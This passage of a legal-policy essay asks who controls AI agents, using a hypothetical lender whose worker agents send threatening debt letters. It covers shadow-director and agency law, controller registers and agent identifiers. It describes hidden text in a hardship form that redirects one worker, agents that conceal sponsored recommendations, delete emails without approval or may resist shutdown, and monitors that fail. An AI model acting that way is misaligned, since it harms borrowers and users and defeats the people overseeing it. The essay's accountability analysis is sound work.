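Bell's short answer was that such a system cannot be a shadow director in Australia. A company can be one because a statute includes companies among "persons", but no statute includes AI systems. An AI system cannot be an appointed director either, since the Australian Corporations Act requires appointed directors to be individuals aged 18 or over. A board also cannot escape responsibility by handing its decisions to an AI system, because the Act lets directors delegate their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person", and an AI system is none of these.

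Bell then asked why the answer should depend on personhood. If the rule is meant to reach those with "real influence" over a company, as *Deverell* put it, why not hold an AI system with that much influence to the standards expected of directors? Bell, a sitting judge who might have to decide such a case, left the question open. Bell also asked how a system without legal personality would answer for a breach, and whether liability would fall on the company that provides the system, the company that uses it, or both. A further question was whether it should matter if the company using the system could configure it.

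Some legal scholars think the law can impose duties on AI systems without making them persons. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can give legal effect to what an artificial agent does while keeping humans responsible. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors would place legal duties directly on agents, and developers would design them to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would help the people the agents work for. Under such a rule, the lender's orchestrator would have a duty not to order unlawful threats. That could prevent some threatening letters, but if the orchestrator broke the rule, the borrower would still need a human or a company to sue.

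### Why incentives, monitoring and penalties work less well

Lawyers and economists recognise three main ways to keep a human agent, in the legal sense, loyal to a principal. The principal can offer incentives beforehand, monitor the work and enforce penalties afterwards. Kolt argues that all three work less well on AI agents.

Incentives work only if the agent wants something. A bonus or the threat of a fine influences a human debt collector who wants money, but the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, quoted by Kolt, write that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer might try to train an agent to value its own resources, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence rather than motivation. If the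 fourth worker wrote threats because it misjudged what a collector may lawfully write, no reward would have helped.

Monitoring AI agents becomes expensive when they work faster than people and an operator can run many copies at once. The agents' actions may also be hard to predict or interpret, and it is difficult for people to check a system meant to outperform them. A second group of agents could do the checking. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) report in *Designing Loyalty* that FedEx has organised its agents into managers, auditors and workers. But Kolt warns that monitoring agents can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and that monitoring identifies misconduct without preventing or penalising it.

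Penalties are the least promising option. A principal can dismiss a human agent, a regulator can withdraw the agent's licence, and others can refuse to deal with one who has a bad reputation. An AI agent does not by default value money, freedom or reputation. An operator can shut it down, but Kolt notes that this may be disruptive where much depends on the agent, and that some agents may be able to resist.

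Kolt's points about monitoring and shutdown matter more for an operator with thousands of agents or a service that cannot pause than for the lender. The lender could have paid someone to read a sample of its 1,000 letters, and it would have lost little by stopping four workers. The argument about incentives applies to systems of any size.

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic. According to The Regulatory Review, they argue that the technical infrastructure connecting agents to their developers already constrains agents, arguably more strongly than the law constrains human agents. They may well be right, but people decide how to use that infrastructure. A developer can block threatening letters and an operator can require approval before any letter is sent, and both have money and reputations to lose. Kolt's argument is therefore a reason to keep looking up the delegation chain until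 we find a human being or a company.

### Developers as shadow principals

The developer is a company, so it meets the personhood requirement. It is harder to say whether training a model counts as giving directions or instructions. Lee, who calls developers "shadow principals", examines a related problem in American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others.

All four words that Lee uses for developers' influence fit the debt case. The developer's influence is persistent and extensive because training affects every run and every letter, and obscured because the manager cannot see it. It is incomplete because the developer did not choose the lender's goal, borrowers or tools.

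Agency law has no obvious place for the developer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law which Kolt quotes, describes agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The developer is not an ordinary principal, because the workers collect debts for the lender, and it is not an ordinary legal agent either, because it did not agree to collect the debts itself. But it is more than a bystander, because it shaped how the workers behave.

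According to The Regulatory Review, Lee argues that courts therefore have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on developers that would protect users and third parties. Lee thinks that shadow principals even undermine the goals of agency law for AI agents. Lee would keep agency law but adapt existing obligations, such as a legal agent's duty of loyalty to the principal, to account for the developer's influence.

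A duty of loyalty would help the lender most. If the developer had trained its model to recommend the developer's own payment service, for instance, the lender could complain of divided loyalty. The duty may not help the borrower, because a worker that sends threats may be serving the lender loyally. To help the borrower, the law would also have to give developers duties towards outsiders.

It is uncertain how often developers steer agents against their users. Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent introduced in April 2025, buys goods from other websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, and that no rule requires developers to disclose such conflicts of interest. This shows that Amazon has a motive and an opportunity to steer shoppers towards its own products,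 but not that it has done so.

Cheong and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2026) on 23 language models. Most of them recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship, and they promoted payday loans when instructed to in their system prompts. This shows that models can carry out this kind of steering, but it is weaker evidence about developers, because operators write system prompts too.

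Stocker and Lehr approach the same problem through economics, where a principal-agent problem arises when someone relies on another party whose work they can only partly observe and control. They add that an AI agent may be a "double agent", which appears to serve its user while favouring a developer, a platform or an advertiser. Users who believe they have exclusive control do not look for such influence and so cannot counter it. The influence may also grow, because when agents browse the web in place of people, advertisements on websites lose their audience, and advertisers may put their money into AI development instead.

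Stocker and Lehr expect users who take an agent off the shelf to be more exposed than users with the data and skills to customise it. A large bank could test a model on old accounts and adjust it before it wrote to anyone, while a small lender would probably accept what it was sold. Their essay is a forecast and contains no measurements. They conclude that governance will depend on systems for detecting when agents serve someone else's interests. Lee's proposal also depends on such detection, since a duty of loyalty is of little use to people who cannot tell when someone has broken it.

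The developer could be a shadow director of the workers without influencing everything they do, because CMS reads *Deverell* as requiring influence only over core activities. The requirement of "directions or instructions" is harder to meet. A business school influences how its graduates run companies for decades, but nobody would call it their shadow director. Cheong and colleagues would object that a developer does more than teach, because its training "constitutes" the agent's reasoning. But general training and specific orders seem different enough to treat separately. A developer whose training left a model slightly too forceful about debts has not given an instruction in the ordinary sense. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that does give one, by using system prompts to make a shopping agent favour shops that share revenue with the developer. That developer could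 count as a controller of the purchases.

### Workers obey by design

A board's record of compliance is informative because the directors could have refused. Worker agents, however, exist to carry out tasks that others give them, so they would obey the orchestrator in every such system, even one with no hidden controller. The "accustomed to act" criterion would therefore not distinguish systems that have a hidden controller from those that don't.

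Agents may be less obedient than this suggests, but that does not make the habit requirement more useful, because an agent's mistaken disobedience is not evidence of who is in charge. Cheong and colleagues cite several studies in which models missed more of a user's requirements as the instructions became more complex, and others in which models complied with harmful requests they should have refused. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention a Meta AI security researcher whose agent deleted emails in February 2026, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval.

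A better reply is to look at which instructions prevail when they conflict. Suppose the lender's system prompt forbids any mention of employers, the orchestrator tells the worker to use "every available pressure", and the letters mention employers. The orchestrator's instruction has then prevailed over the lender's. An investigator can test whether the phrase about pressure made the difference by running the worker again without it and comparing the letters. This would take many runs because a model's output varies. A liquidator can't run the same test on a board, because nobody can repeat a past meeting with one email left out.

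### A habit needs time to form

A worker agent may receive one task, finish it in ten minutes and never run again. On a strict reading of "accustomed to act", such an agent would not meet the test, because it does not run long enough to establish a pattern of following instructions.

The natural answer is to look for the habit in the system instead of in each worker. Kolt notes that an operator can copy a trained model as many times as it likes, which it cannot do with a human agent. If the lender starts new workers every Monday with the same model and instructions, it matters little that last week's workers are gone. The manager's goals have governed each week's letters, and the record of past weeks can show this.

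This does not help with a first campaign, because four workers could send 1,000 letters in an afternoon, before there is any history to examine. A human board that had just met its controller could hardly do so much damage so quickly.

It may be better to drop the habit requirement for agents. Courts need it for companies because a single email to a board is ambiguous. The text that starts a worker agent is less ambiguous, because it sets the task and the worker has no other reason to write to those 250 borrowers.

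### Several parties in control at once

Section 251 refers to "a person", but control over an agent is usually divided. Cheong and colleagues locate it in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the system prompt, the tools, the safety filters and the software that runs the agent. A different company may be responsible for each. A test meant to identify one controller could identify five, or none if each company says the others are in control.

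Company law is more flexible than this objection implies. In *Mea*, one of the two men was a shadow director of all three companies and the other of two of them, so both men controlled those two companies at the same time. Vistra quotes the Australian judge who asked where effective decision-making lay as including the words "for some or all purposes", which allows for different controllers in different areas.

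However, the men in *Mea* both dictated policy on the same matter. The lender's manager and the developer control different things and have probably never communicated. They also do not fit the American category of coprincipals, two or more people who appoint the same legal agent to act for them in one matter, because the developer did not appoint anyone to collect the lender's debts.

The shadow director test would work better if it applied to particular decisions. The manager decided how much money to recover and by when. The lender decided whether a human would read the letters. The developer largely decided which requests the model would refuse. A claimant complaining about threats could then focus on whoever controlled the tone of the letters and the checks on them, and ignore the company that supplied the address database.

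The orchestrator adds another complication because it creates workers itself. Under the American rules that Kolt describes, a legal agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency when the principal is out of reach. Orchestrators start workers routinely, sometimes without the user asking. A court could treat the operator's choice of such a system as consent, which seems reasonable if the operator knew how it worked. But a manager who saw only a box for typing a goal may not have known that the system would create workers.

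### An agent has no independent judgement to give up

Shadow direction is wrong partly because the board has a duty to exercise independent judgement and should have resisted it. In Australia, Bell notes, directors must keep their own discretion, and one who improperly acts "blindly at the direction of another person" breaches a duty. Worker agents have no such duty, so one that obeys has not given up any discretion it was supposed to keep. Cheong and colleagues argue that agents also lack a human being's independent reasons for caution, so people must supply every safeguard through training, system prompts or explicit instructions.

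A test of control need not require a surrender of discretion, which the Court of Appeal in *Deverell* treated as sufficient but not necessary. Refusals are useful evidence of who has control. If the manager had asked for threats and the workers had declined to write them, the developer's safety training or the lender's system prompt would have overridden the manager's request.

The distinction between instruction and pressure, on which Apple won the Buzzle case, is harder to apply to AI agents. Suppose a borrower tells the worker that she will complain to the regulator unless she gets until March to pay, and the worker agrees. It would be hard to tell whether the worker weighed her threat against the lender's interests or followed the message because it was forceful.

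The worker's written reasoning may not settle the matter. Cheong and colleagues cite research by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out features that influenced the answer. Repeating the exchange without the threat would show whether the threat made a difference, but not whether the worker exercised judgement. For agents, a court may have to abandon that question and ask whether the person had any authority to give the worker orders. The borrower had none, so she would not be a controller however forcefully she wrote.

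### The company form is a lawful shield

Courts are cautious about treating outsiders as directors partly because the company form has a lawful purpose, which is to let people invest in a business without risking everything they own. According to Mondaq's *When is a director not a director*, the majority in *Holland* began from the fact that Holland and the company through which he acted were separate legal persons.

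No statute gives people limited liability for putting an orchestrator between themselves and a worker, and there is no separate person to whom a court could attribute the manager's acts. This difference from company law mostly helps claimants, because a test for agents can be broader than the shadow director test without undermining limited liability.

Operators could reply that delegating to software is also useful and lawful. A test that treated every employee who types a goal as a controller might discourage ordinary work, or leave junior staff responsible for systems their employers chose. These risks are a reason to distinguish carefully between the manager and the lender, but they do not justify a shield as strong as the one companies have.

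Anyone who wants the stronger protection can also add a company. For example, the lender's owners could set up a subsidiary to hold the account and run the agents. The borrower would then have to prove control over both the agents and the subsidiary, and *Holland* might still block the claim about the subsidiary.

### Instructions to agents can leave a better record

An order to a board may be a phone call or a few words after a meeting, and it may leave almost no evidence. St John's Chambers' *Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy v Rahman* (2020) describes such a case. Immigration officers arrested four migrant workers and asked three of them who the boss was. One named a "Mr Rahman", and no officer asked who he was or what he did. The government later tried to ban a man called Luthfur Rahman from acting as a director. He replied that his name was common and that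 he had nothing to do with the business. His letters gave a different mobile number from the one an officer had noted, but the government never rang the noted number.

Neither the workers nor the company's registered director gave evidence at the trial. DKLM's *Businessman fends off shadow director claim following raid* reports that Rahman defeated the claim. The judge, Paul Matthews, recorded that the government had alleged de facto rather than shadow directorship, but a shadow-director claim would have needed much the same evidence.

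A language-model agent can receive instructions only as text or other data. The lender can therefore keep every instruction, with its time and sender, and compare it with the letters that followed. Few liquidators have had such a complete record. This record is the best general reply to the objections above, because a court that can read the instructions has less need to infer control from years of obedience.

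The record starts when someone types the goal, so it would not show that a director of the lender had told the manager over lunch to "frighten them a bit". Such an instruction is as hard to prove here as in any company. The lender's record also would not show what the developer's training contributed. Cheong and colleagues point out that, without internal logs and the developer's prompts, it is unclear whether a harmful output came from careless testing, a risk that someone knowingly accepted or a deliberate trade-off between dangers. What the record shows also depends heavily on how the operator designs its logs, and existing logs are mostly designed to help engineers find bugs.

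### A test based on power over the system

Neither Bell nor Lee offers a replacement for section 251, so any new wording must be inferred from the cases and from how agent systems work. One possibility is to ask who had the power to set the system's goals, change its instructions or stop it, rather than look for obedience and habit.

Each part of the test has some support. The Australian judge's phrase "for some or all purposes" suggests that one person may set the goals while another controls the tools. Bell's question about who was able to configure the system concerns the power to change instructions. The power to stop the agent appears in Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a US bill proposed in June 2026. According to The Regulatory Review, it would require consumer agents to work under an authorisation that the user can revoke. None of these sources proposes combining the three powers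 into a test for hidden controllers.

| Candidate | Set the goals | Change the instructions | Stop the system |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Lender | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager | Yes, for this campaign | The task, but perhaps not the system prompt | Probably, for this campaign |
| Orchestrator | Subtasks only | Those of its workers | Its workers only |
| Developer | No | Not the lender's, though it can change the model | Yes, by withdrawing access to the model |
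| Outsider | In effect, for the fourth worker | Yes, until someone finds the hidden text | No |

This test would treat the orchestrator's powers as the lender's, because the lender granted them and the orchestrator is not a person who can answer for their use. The outsider would now count as a controller, but only of the fourth worker and only while the planted text had an effect. The test would have to cover people who take power without permission, because a test limited to legitimate authority would miss the outsider again. It would still exclude the borrower who asked for time until March, because she made a request and did not disguise it as an order from the lender.

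The weakness of the new wording is that it could cover people who hold power but never use it. A majority shareholder who could dismiss the board is not a shadow director for that reason alone, since section 251 requires directions or instructions that the board actually follows. Similarly, the developer and a company that hosts the model can each cut off the lender's access to it, but both may be unaware that the letters exist. If that power were enough by itself, both would count as hidden controllers.

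The test could deal with this by treating the three powers differently. Someone who actually sets the goal or changes the instructions would be a controller of whatever that choice governs. The power to stop the system would count only against someone who knew what it was doing, or had clear warning of it, and let it continue. The manager who opened the fourth worker's letters on the first day and left it running would meet that condition. So would a developer that received fifty complaints about the same lender and did nothing, if it could connect the complaints to the lender's account.

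## Declaring controllers in advance: ownership registers and agent identifiers

Anyone who relies on the shadow director test has to work out from emails and payments, after the damage is done, who was in charge. With a register of controllers, the people who control a company must declare themselves in advance, so that a creditor or an investigator can look up their names.

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, regardless of who is named in its papers. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) cites a World Bank finding that 70% of grand corruption cases involved anonymously owned companies. It also describes how Czech campaigners used Slovakia's public register in 2018 to find that their prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company.

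The UK has had a register of "people with significant control" since April 2016. Companies House, the government agency that registers companies, publishes it online.

### The five conditions

According to the UK government's *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025), an individual must register as a controller of a company if he or she meets any one of five conditions:

- holding more than 25% of the shares;
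- holding more than 25% of the voting rights;
- having the right to appoint or remove a majority of the directors;
- otherwise having the right to exercise "significant influence or control", or actually exercising it;
- having or exercising such influence or control over a trust or firm that itself meets one of the other conditions.

Shares, votes and appointment rights usually appear in documents, so a company can check them fairly easily. Michael Holland set up the trusts that held the voting shares in his 42 companies, so the condition about trusts might have covered him if he could also direct the trustees.

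"Significant influence or control" is the catch-all, and it comes closest to the shadow director test. The UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of "significant influence or control" over companies* (2026) treats influence and control as alternatives. A person has control if they can direct what the company does, and significant influence if they can ensure that it generally does what they want. They need not seek to profit from it. One example is a founder who has sold nearly all her shares but still advises the majority shareholders, who almost always vote as she recommends. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) adds the example of a relative who no longer runs the family business but still approves its major financial decisions.

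The catch-all covers every shadow director. It also covers an outsider who regularly directs or influences "a significant section of the board", which may be less than the majority that Mr Justice Hart required in *Sinai*, and people who have never used their power. Someone with an absolute veto over the business plan may have to register even if they have approved every plan so far, whereas a shadow director must have given instructions that the board followed. The broader test is easier to justify here because registration only makes a person's role public and does not make them liable for the company's debts.

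The rules make exceptions for people in ordinary roles, such as lawyers, accountants, suppliers, customers, lenders and directors. Apple would therefore not have had to register as a controller of Buzzle merely because it supplied stock on credit. But the exception no longer applies if the role goes well beyond its usual limits or is only one of several ways the person has influence. The guidance gives the example of a director who also owns intellectual property that the business depends on and uses it to get her way.

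### Who must report, and what happens if they do not

A company must look for its controllers. When it has reason to think someone is one, it must send them a notice within 14 days, and they have a month to reply. The company can also write to people who merely know about the arrangement, such as a nominee or a relative, and they must reply too. A controller who has not received a notice must come forward within a month.

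Failing to respond without a reasonable excuse is a crime, punishable by a fine or prison. The company can also freeze the person's interest so that they can't sell their shares, vote or receive dividends, which may be worse for an investor than a fine.

When another company holds the shares, the UK company reports on the register only the first company above it that has to declare its own controllers. Anyone who wants to find the human being at the top has to look up one company after another. If the next company up is foreign and unlisted, the UK company must look through it for someone with a majority stake.

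This leaves a gap when no one holds a majority of the parent company. If three siblings each own a third of a foreign company that owns the lender, the lender can truthfully report that it has no registrable controller, unless the siblings act together or one of them dominates.

For most of the register's history, Companies House did not check that the people on it were who they claimed to be. Since 18 November 2025, controllers and directors have had to verify their identity. Each receives a personal code and uses it to link their verified identity to every company where they have a role. The public can see a controller's name, nationality, country of residence, month and year of birth and correspondence address, but not their home address. Companies House can hide the whole entry if publication would create a serious risk of violence or intimidation.

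The penalties for skipping the check are small. Companies House's published penalty for a minor first offence is £250, and anyone who complies within 28 days of a warning pays nothing. Under its enforcement policy, prosecution is more likely after three offences in five years or where someone has used fraudulent documents. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports its first convictions for these offences, in September 2026. Three directors received fines of £80 to £307, plus costs. The cases concerned paperwork and did not involve anyone hiding who ran a company.

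Lying to the registrar is a separate offence. However, the Law Society's *Confirming identity verification to Companies House as a solicitor* explains that a company does not commit the basic offence if it reasonably relied on someone else's information that turned out to be false. A company deceived by its own controller may therefore have a defence. This is fair to the company, but it means the false entry can stay on the register until somebody investigates.

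### One year of identity checks

*Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reports that about 90% of live companies had complied with identity verification requirements by November 2026, and that Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) puts compliance at 88.1% on 11 November, based on requirements linked to each company's annual confirmation statement.

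That statement is mainly a check on directors, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to controllers who hold no office. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) cites official figures for the end of June, when 55% of directors but only 42% of controllers had reported a verified identity. Both figures have presumably risen since. Companies House expects that by the end of March 2027 every company will have complied or be on its way to compliance or enforcement.

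The checks did prompt people to look at their entries. Companies House accepted 15,300 changes to controllers' details in the week before verification became compulsory, 62% more than a year earlier (*Third progress report*, 2026). Some people were probably correcting old mistakes and others may have been removing their names, but the total does not separate the two.

### Missing, impossible and nominee entries

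In *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, Jofre and Knobel (2025) analysed records for 6.1 million companies and other entities before identity checks became compulsory. They found that 1.2 million of these entities (20%) listed no individual owner. About 1.1 million of those had no ownership record, and the rest named only other companies.

The 20% includes companies that broke the rules or made mistakes, but also companies that lawfully have no controller, such as one with five equal shareholders who act independently. It therefore doesn't measure how many companies have something to hide. The entries for the other 80% may also be inaccurate. An earlier study by the campaign group Global Witness found that 87% of companies listed at least one owner after the register's first two years. Coverage had therefore not obviously improved by 2025, although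 the two studies may have counted differently.

Some register entries cannot be true. Jofre and Knobel found a company with 41 registered owners, each of whom claimed between 25% and 50% of the votes. Those claims add up to more than 1,000%, and checking the total at filing would have caught the error.

A false entry that looks plausible is harder to find. One person appeared as the owner of 1,296 entities, and earlier investigations had linked that person to a firm that sells ready-made companies. Jofre and Knobel stress that such figures do not prove wrongdoing, but they think people with more than 20 entries are likely to be senior managers or nominees. The *Third progress report* describes three connected firms that had helped overseas clients register more than 11,000 UK companies, many at a single address where the post piled up. The firms made no money-laundering checks, and the High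 Court shut them down.

Identity checks work well against invented people and stolen names, but much less well against a nominee, who has a real passport and is willing to show it. The nominee director in the *Cavendish* case would have passed easily.

An outsider like the man who really ran that company's finances should appear under the catch-all condition, but it accounts for only 4.2% of declared interests. The true share of such controllers may be somewhat higher, because anyone who already meets one of the conditions on shares, votes or board appointments need not declare influence as well. Still, the register depends on hidden controllers deciding that they meet a rather vague test and then declaring it.

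Officials do not seem to know how often the person on the register is the person in control. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the government's measures of accuracy included up-to-date filings, verified identities, and corrections or removals (Parallel Parliament, *Companies House*, 2026). These all count administrative activity. To estimate the rate of false declarations, someone would have to pick a few hundred companies at random and investigate who controls each one.

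### Privacy in Europe and cost in the United States

The main legal defeat for public registers came on 22 November 2022, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about Luxembourg's register. The court struck down the EU rule that had opened ownership data to any member of the public. It held that open access seriously interfered with owners' privacy and that EU lawmakers had not shown it to be strictly necessary for fighting money laundering.

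The court has since taken a similar view of shareholders. Seventeen minority shareholders challenged a Latvian law that put their names, personal identification numbers and contact details online, where an unidentified user could download them in bulk. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), issued in September 2026, held that EU law bars publishing shareholders' personal data online without any condition on access, such as a legitimate interest.

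The EU's replacement for public ownership registers is also based on "legitimate interest". Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* explains that, under the Sixth Anti-Money Laundering Directive, journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering or related crimes are presumed to qualify and need not apply again for each company. The deadlines for the access rules, set out in eucrim's *New Anti-Money Laundering Directive (AMLD 6)*, were in July 2025 and July 2026. Many governments missed them or did not tell the Commission what they had done. Abbott Pugh's *Two months on* (2026) reports that the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27 member states on 25 September 2026, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, and gave them two months to reply.

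A borrower in one of those countries who wanted to know who owned a threatening lender would have to show a legitimate interest, which journalists are presumed to have. Few people in debt are likely to try. British figures suggest that having to apply deters many people. Since August 2025 the public has been able to apply for unpublished information about trusts on the UK's separate register of foreign companies that own land. By the end of March 2026 Companies House had received 27 applications and approved eight. People had searched the open part of that register more than four million times, though over a longer period.

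The United States cut back its ownership register on grounds of cost. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency, for a database closed to the public. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out their American owners. The Treasury presented the change as relief for small businesses. The exemption also removed most of the register's value, since a person who wanted to hide could form an American company.

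### What an agent identifier would contain

An AI agent has no shareholders or board, so a register of agents could not use the 25% thresholds. It would have to depend on something like the catch-all condition, the least reliable part of the company register. But software can attach a declaration to each agent and to each message it sends, which nobody can do with a company's letters and phone calls.

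*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) argues for identifying each "instance", meaning one running copy of a system. An account name is not precise enough, since it only separates one user's activity from another's. The lender's four workers all run under one account, so an investigator could not tell from the account name which of them wrote the threats. Documentation about the model is even less precise, because it applies to all the developer's customers.

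No single standard settles what an identifier should contain. For the fourth worker in the debt case, a useful one might look like this:

| Field | Example | Who could confirm it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Instance | A unique code for this worker and the time it started | The software that started it |
| Model | The model's name and version | The developer |
| Operator | The lender's name and company number | The issuer, from the company register |
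| Parent | The identifier of the orchestrator that started the worker | The orchestrator's digital signature |
| Authority | May write to 250 named borrowers until 5 pm | The lender's systems |
| Responsible person | The manager who set the goal, and whoever can stop the system | The lender only |

The company number links the two kinds of register. An identifier needs to lead only to the lender, because the company register should then lead to the people who control the lender. However, the gaps in the company register will also limit an investigator who follows this route.

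The last row matters most for a hidden controller and is the hardest to verify. An issuer can confirm that the lender exists, but it cannot easily check whether the manager chose the goal or was passing on someone else's order.

### Issuing it and binding it to someone

An operator could issue its own identifiers, which would be cheap, but it would be vouching for itself. A developer is better placed because it already knows which account is paying for the model. But it may not know who controls the account, and it has no role when someone runs a downloaded model on their own machines. An independent issuer could check the operator's identity first, as Companies House allows supervised firms, such as accountants, to do for company directors. Those issuers would need policing too, since Companies House had suspended 74 of its supervised firms and struck off another 56 by March 2026.

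Digital signatures bind an agent to a person. The issuer checks who the lender is and certifies that a public key, a long number anyone may see, belongs to the lender. The lender keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to sign its agents' credentials. A bank or website that receives a message can use the public key to check that the lender authorised the agent. The name "Daniel Marsh" could still appear at the bottom of the message, but the signature on the agent's credential would identify the lender.

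South and colleagues, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), propose three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records that the user has allowed the agent to do certain things for a limited time. An ordinary account lacks this record of who authorized a particular agent.

### How a short-lived worker inherits an identity

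A worker that exists for ten minutes cannot wait for an official to approve its registration. Its identity has to come from the orchestrator, in roughly these steps:

1. The lender obtains a certificate, once, from an issuer that has checked who it is.
2. The lender's system gives the orchestrator a signed credential for the campaign, with the manager's name and the limits of the task.
3. The orchestrator starts the fourth worker and gives it a credential of its own, which names the orchestrator as its parent and expires that afternoon.
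4. Anyone who receives the worker's credential checks the signatures in turn, from worker to orchestrator to lender.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that each party in the chain from human user to operator, orchestrator, sub-agent and tool should be able to pass on only authority that it already has. If the lender's credential did not allow contact with employers, the orchestrator could not give the fourth worker permission to write to them. The rule works well for recipients, payments and databases, which software can check against a list. It would not have stopped the threats to the borrowers themselves, because the worker was allowed to write to them and the harm lay in what it wrote.

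Widely used tools do only part of this. OAuth is a standard that lets software use someone's account without having their password. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token cannot link an agent's activities across different services, or a sub-agent's activities to the agent that created it. An extension by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), partly solves the second problem by letting a token name the party now acting and the chain of parties that acted before it. But a service must ignore the earlier parties when it decides whether to allow a request, so the chain is more useful for investigating what happened than for restricting the acting agent.

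The identifier must also outlast the agent. A borrower may open her letter a week after the worker stopped, so someone has to keep both a list of expired identifiers and the audit trail of what each agent did.

### False declarations and borrowed names

Some lies are harder to tell with signed credentials than on a company register. An outsider without the lender's key could not claim that its agent belonged to the lender. A recipient could also automatically reject a credential that had expired or exceeded its parent's authority. That kind of check would have caught the 41 impossible shareholders.

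The signature proves only who issued the credential. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal identifiers, or manipulate an agent into acting for them. In the case of the hardship form with hidden text, the fourth worker would carry a genuine identifier while following a stranger's orders. An investigator who relied on the identifier alone would blame the lender for the stranger's threat. The identifier would still help the borrower, who at present can't find the lender, because the lender has the records that could expose the stranger.

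Nominees would probably cause as much trouble as they do for companies. Someone could pay a student to open an account, pass the identity check and hand over the key. One name behind an implausible number of unrelated systems might be a warning sign, as it is with companies, but the count alone would prove little because a large honest operator may run thousands of agents. A register would also have to refuse an orchestrator as the final name in the chain, much as the Companies Act requires at least one human director.

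### Agents that never register

A company cannot exist without the registrar, which gives Companies House leverage over everyone who wants limited liability. But anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it as an agent without an identifier or anyone's permission, and use it to send letters. The people most anxious to avoid being found would be the most likely to do this.

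The UK's register of foreign landowners suggests a partial way to enforce disclosure against foreign companies. Companies House has little power over a company in another country, but a foreign company that owns British land cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against it without registering. By March 2026 about 33,100 foreign entities had registered. Direct fines have worked less well. Of 445 penalty notices for failing to register, Companies House had reversed, waived or written off 144, in some cases because the entity had since registered or ceased to exist.

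Banks, marketplaces and email providers could act as the land registry does, by refusing to deal with an agent that has no valid identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts some pressure of this kind, as those who deal with agents ask for more information before relying on them. Such refusals would work best against agents that need to move money. They would not stop the Daniel Marsh letters if they went by ordinary post, and finding the sender would then depend on tracing.

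### Privacy and cost

If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine what they know about the person behind it. They could learn, for example, that the same person's agent had booked a clinic, compared loans and looked up a divorce lawyer. An OAuth token cannot link activity across services, which is an advantage for privacy, although *Infrastructure for AI Agents* counts it as a weakness for investigating incidents.

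The European judgments suggest a compromise. A business such as the lender could appear by name because it is a company dealing with the public. A private individual's agent could show a different code to each service, while the issuer kept the person's real name and disclosed it only to someone with a legitimate interest. Most victims would then depend on the issuer's willingness to answer, and the 27 applications for British trust data are a discouraging precedent.

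Cost is probably less of an obstacle than the number of agents suggests. Companies House expected to check between six and seven million people, each of whom needs only one check however many companies they control. An agent scheme could likewise check the lender once and let software issue credentials to any number of workers. Businesses would bear the greater expense of adapting their systems to read the credentials. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists implementation costs, integration with existing systems, tampering and circumvention among the practical challenges.

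### What is in use and what is still on paper

The UK has a company register and identity checks in force, but nothing comparable for AI agents. Most of the proposals for agents are papers or guidance.

The closest thing to an agent identifier in everyday use is a signed web request. In 2025 OpenAI began signing the requests that its ChatGPT agent sends to websites, so that a site can confirm where they came from. The signature identifies OpenAI's service, not the user who gave the agent its task. Identifying the service is less important than identifying the user when looking for a hidden controller, but it does let a website know which company to ask.

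OAuth's token-exchange extension is a finished standard, but operators need not adopt it. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in, concluded in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that existing methods can handle an agent within one organisation but work poorly when agents delegate to further agents across several. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) recommends giving agents identities, but it is voluntary. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and asked for comments.

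Instance identifiers and the three-token scheme are still research proposals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it was too early to tell whether such frameworks would work at scale. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources up to mid-2026, found few documented deployments in which someone could reliably trace each important action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human had delegated, and contest it afterwards.

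## Audit trails that link an action to whoever ordered it

A borrower can use an agent identifier to find the lender, but not to find out where the threat came from. For that, an investigator needs an audit trail, a record from which someone can later establish who did what, on whose order and with what authority. Most software already keeps a log, but it rarely contains enough information to establish all of this.

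### What an ordinary log leaves out

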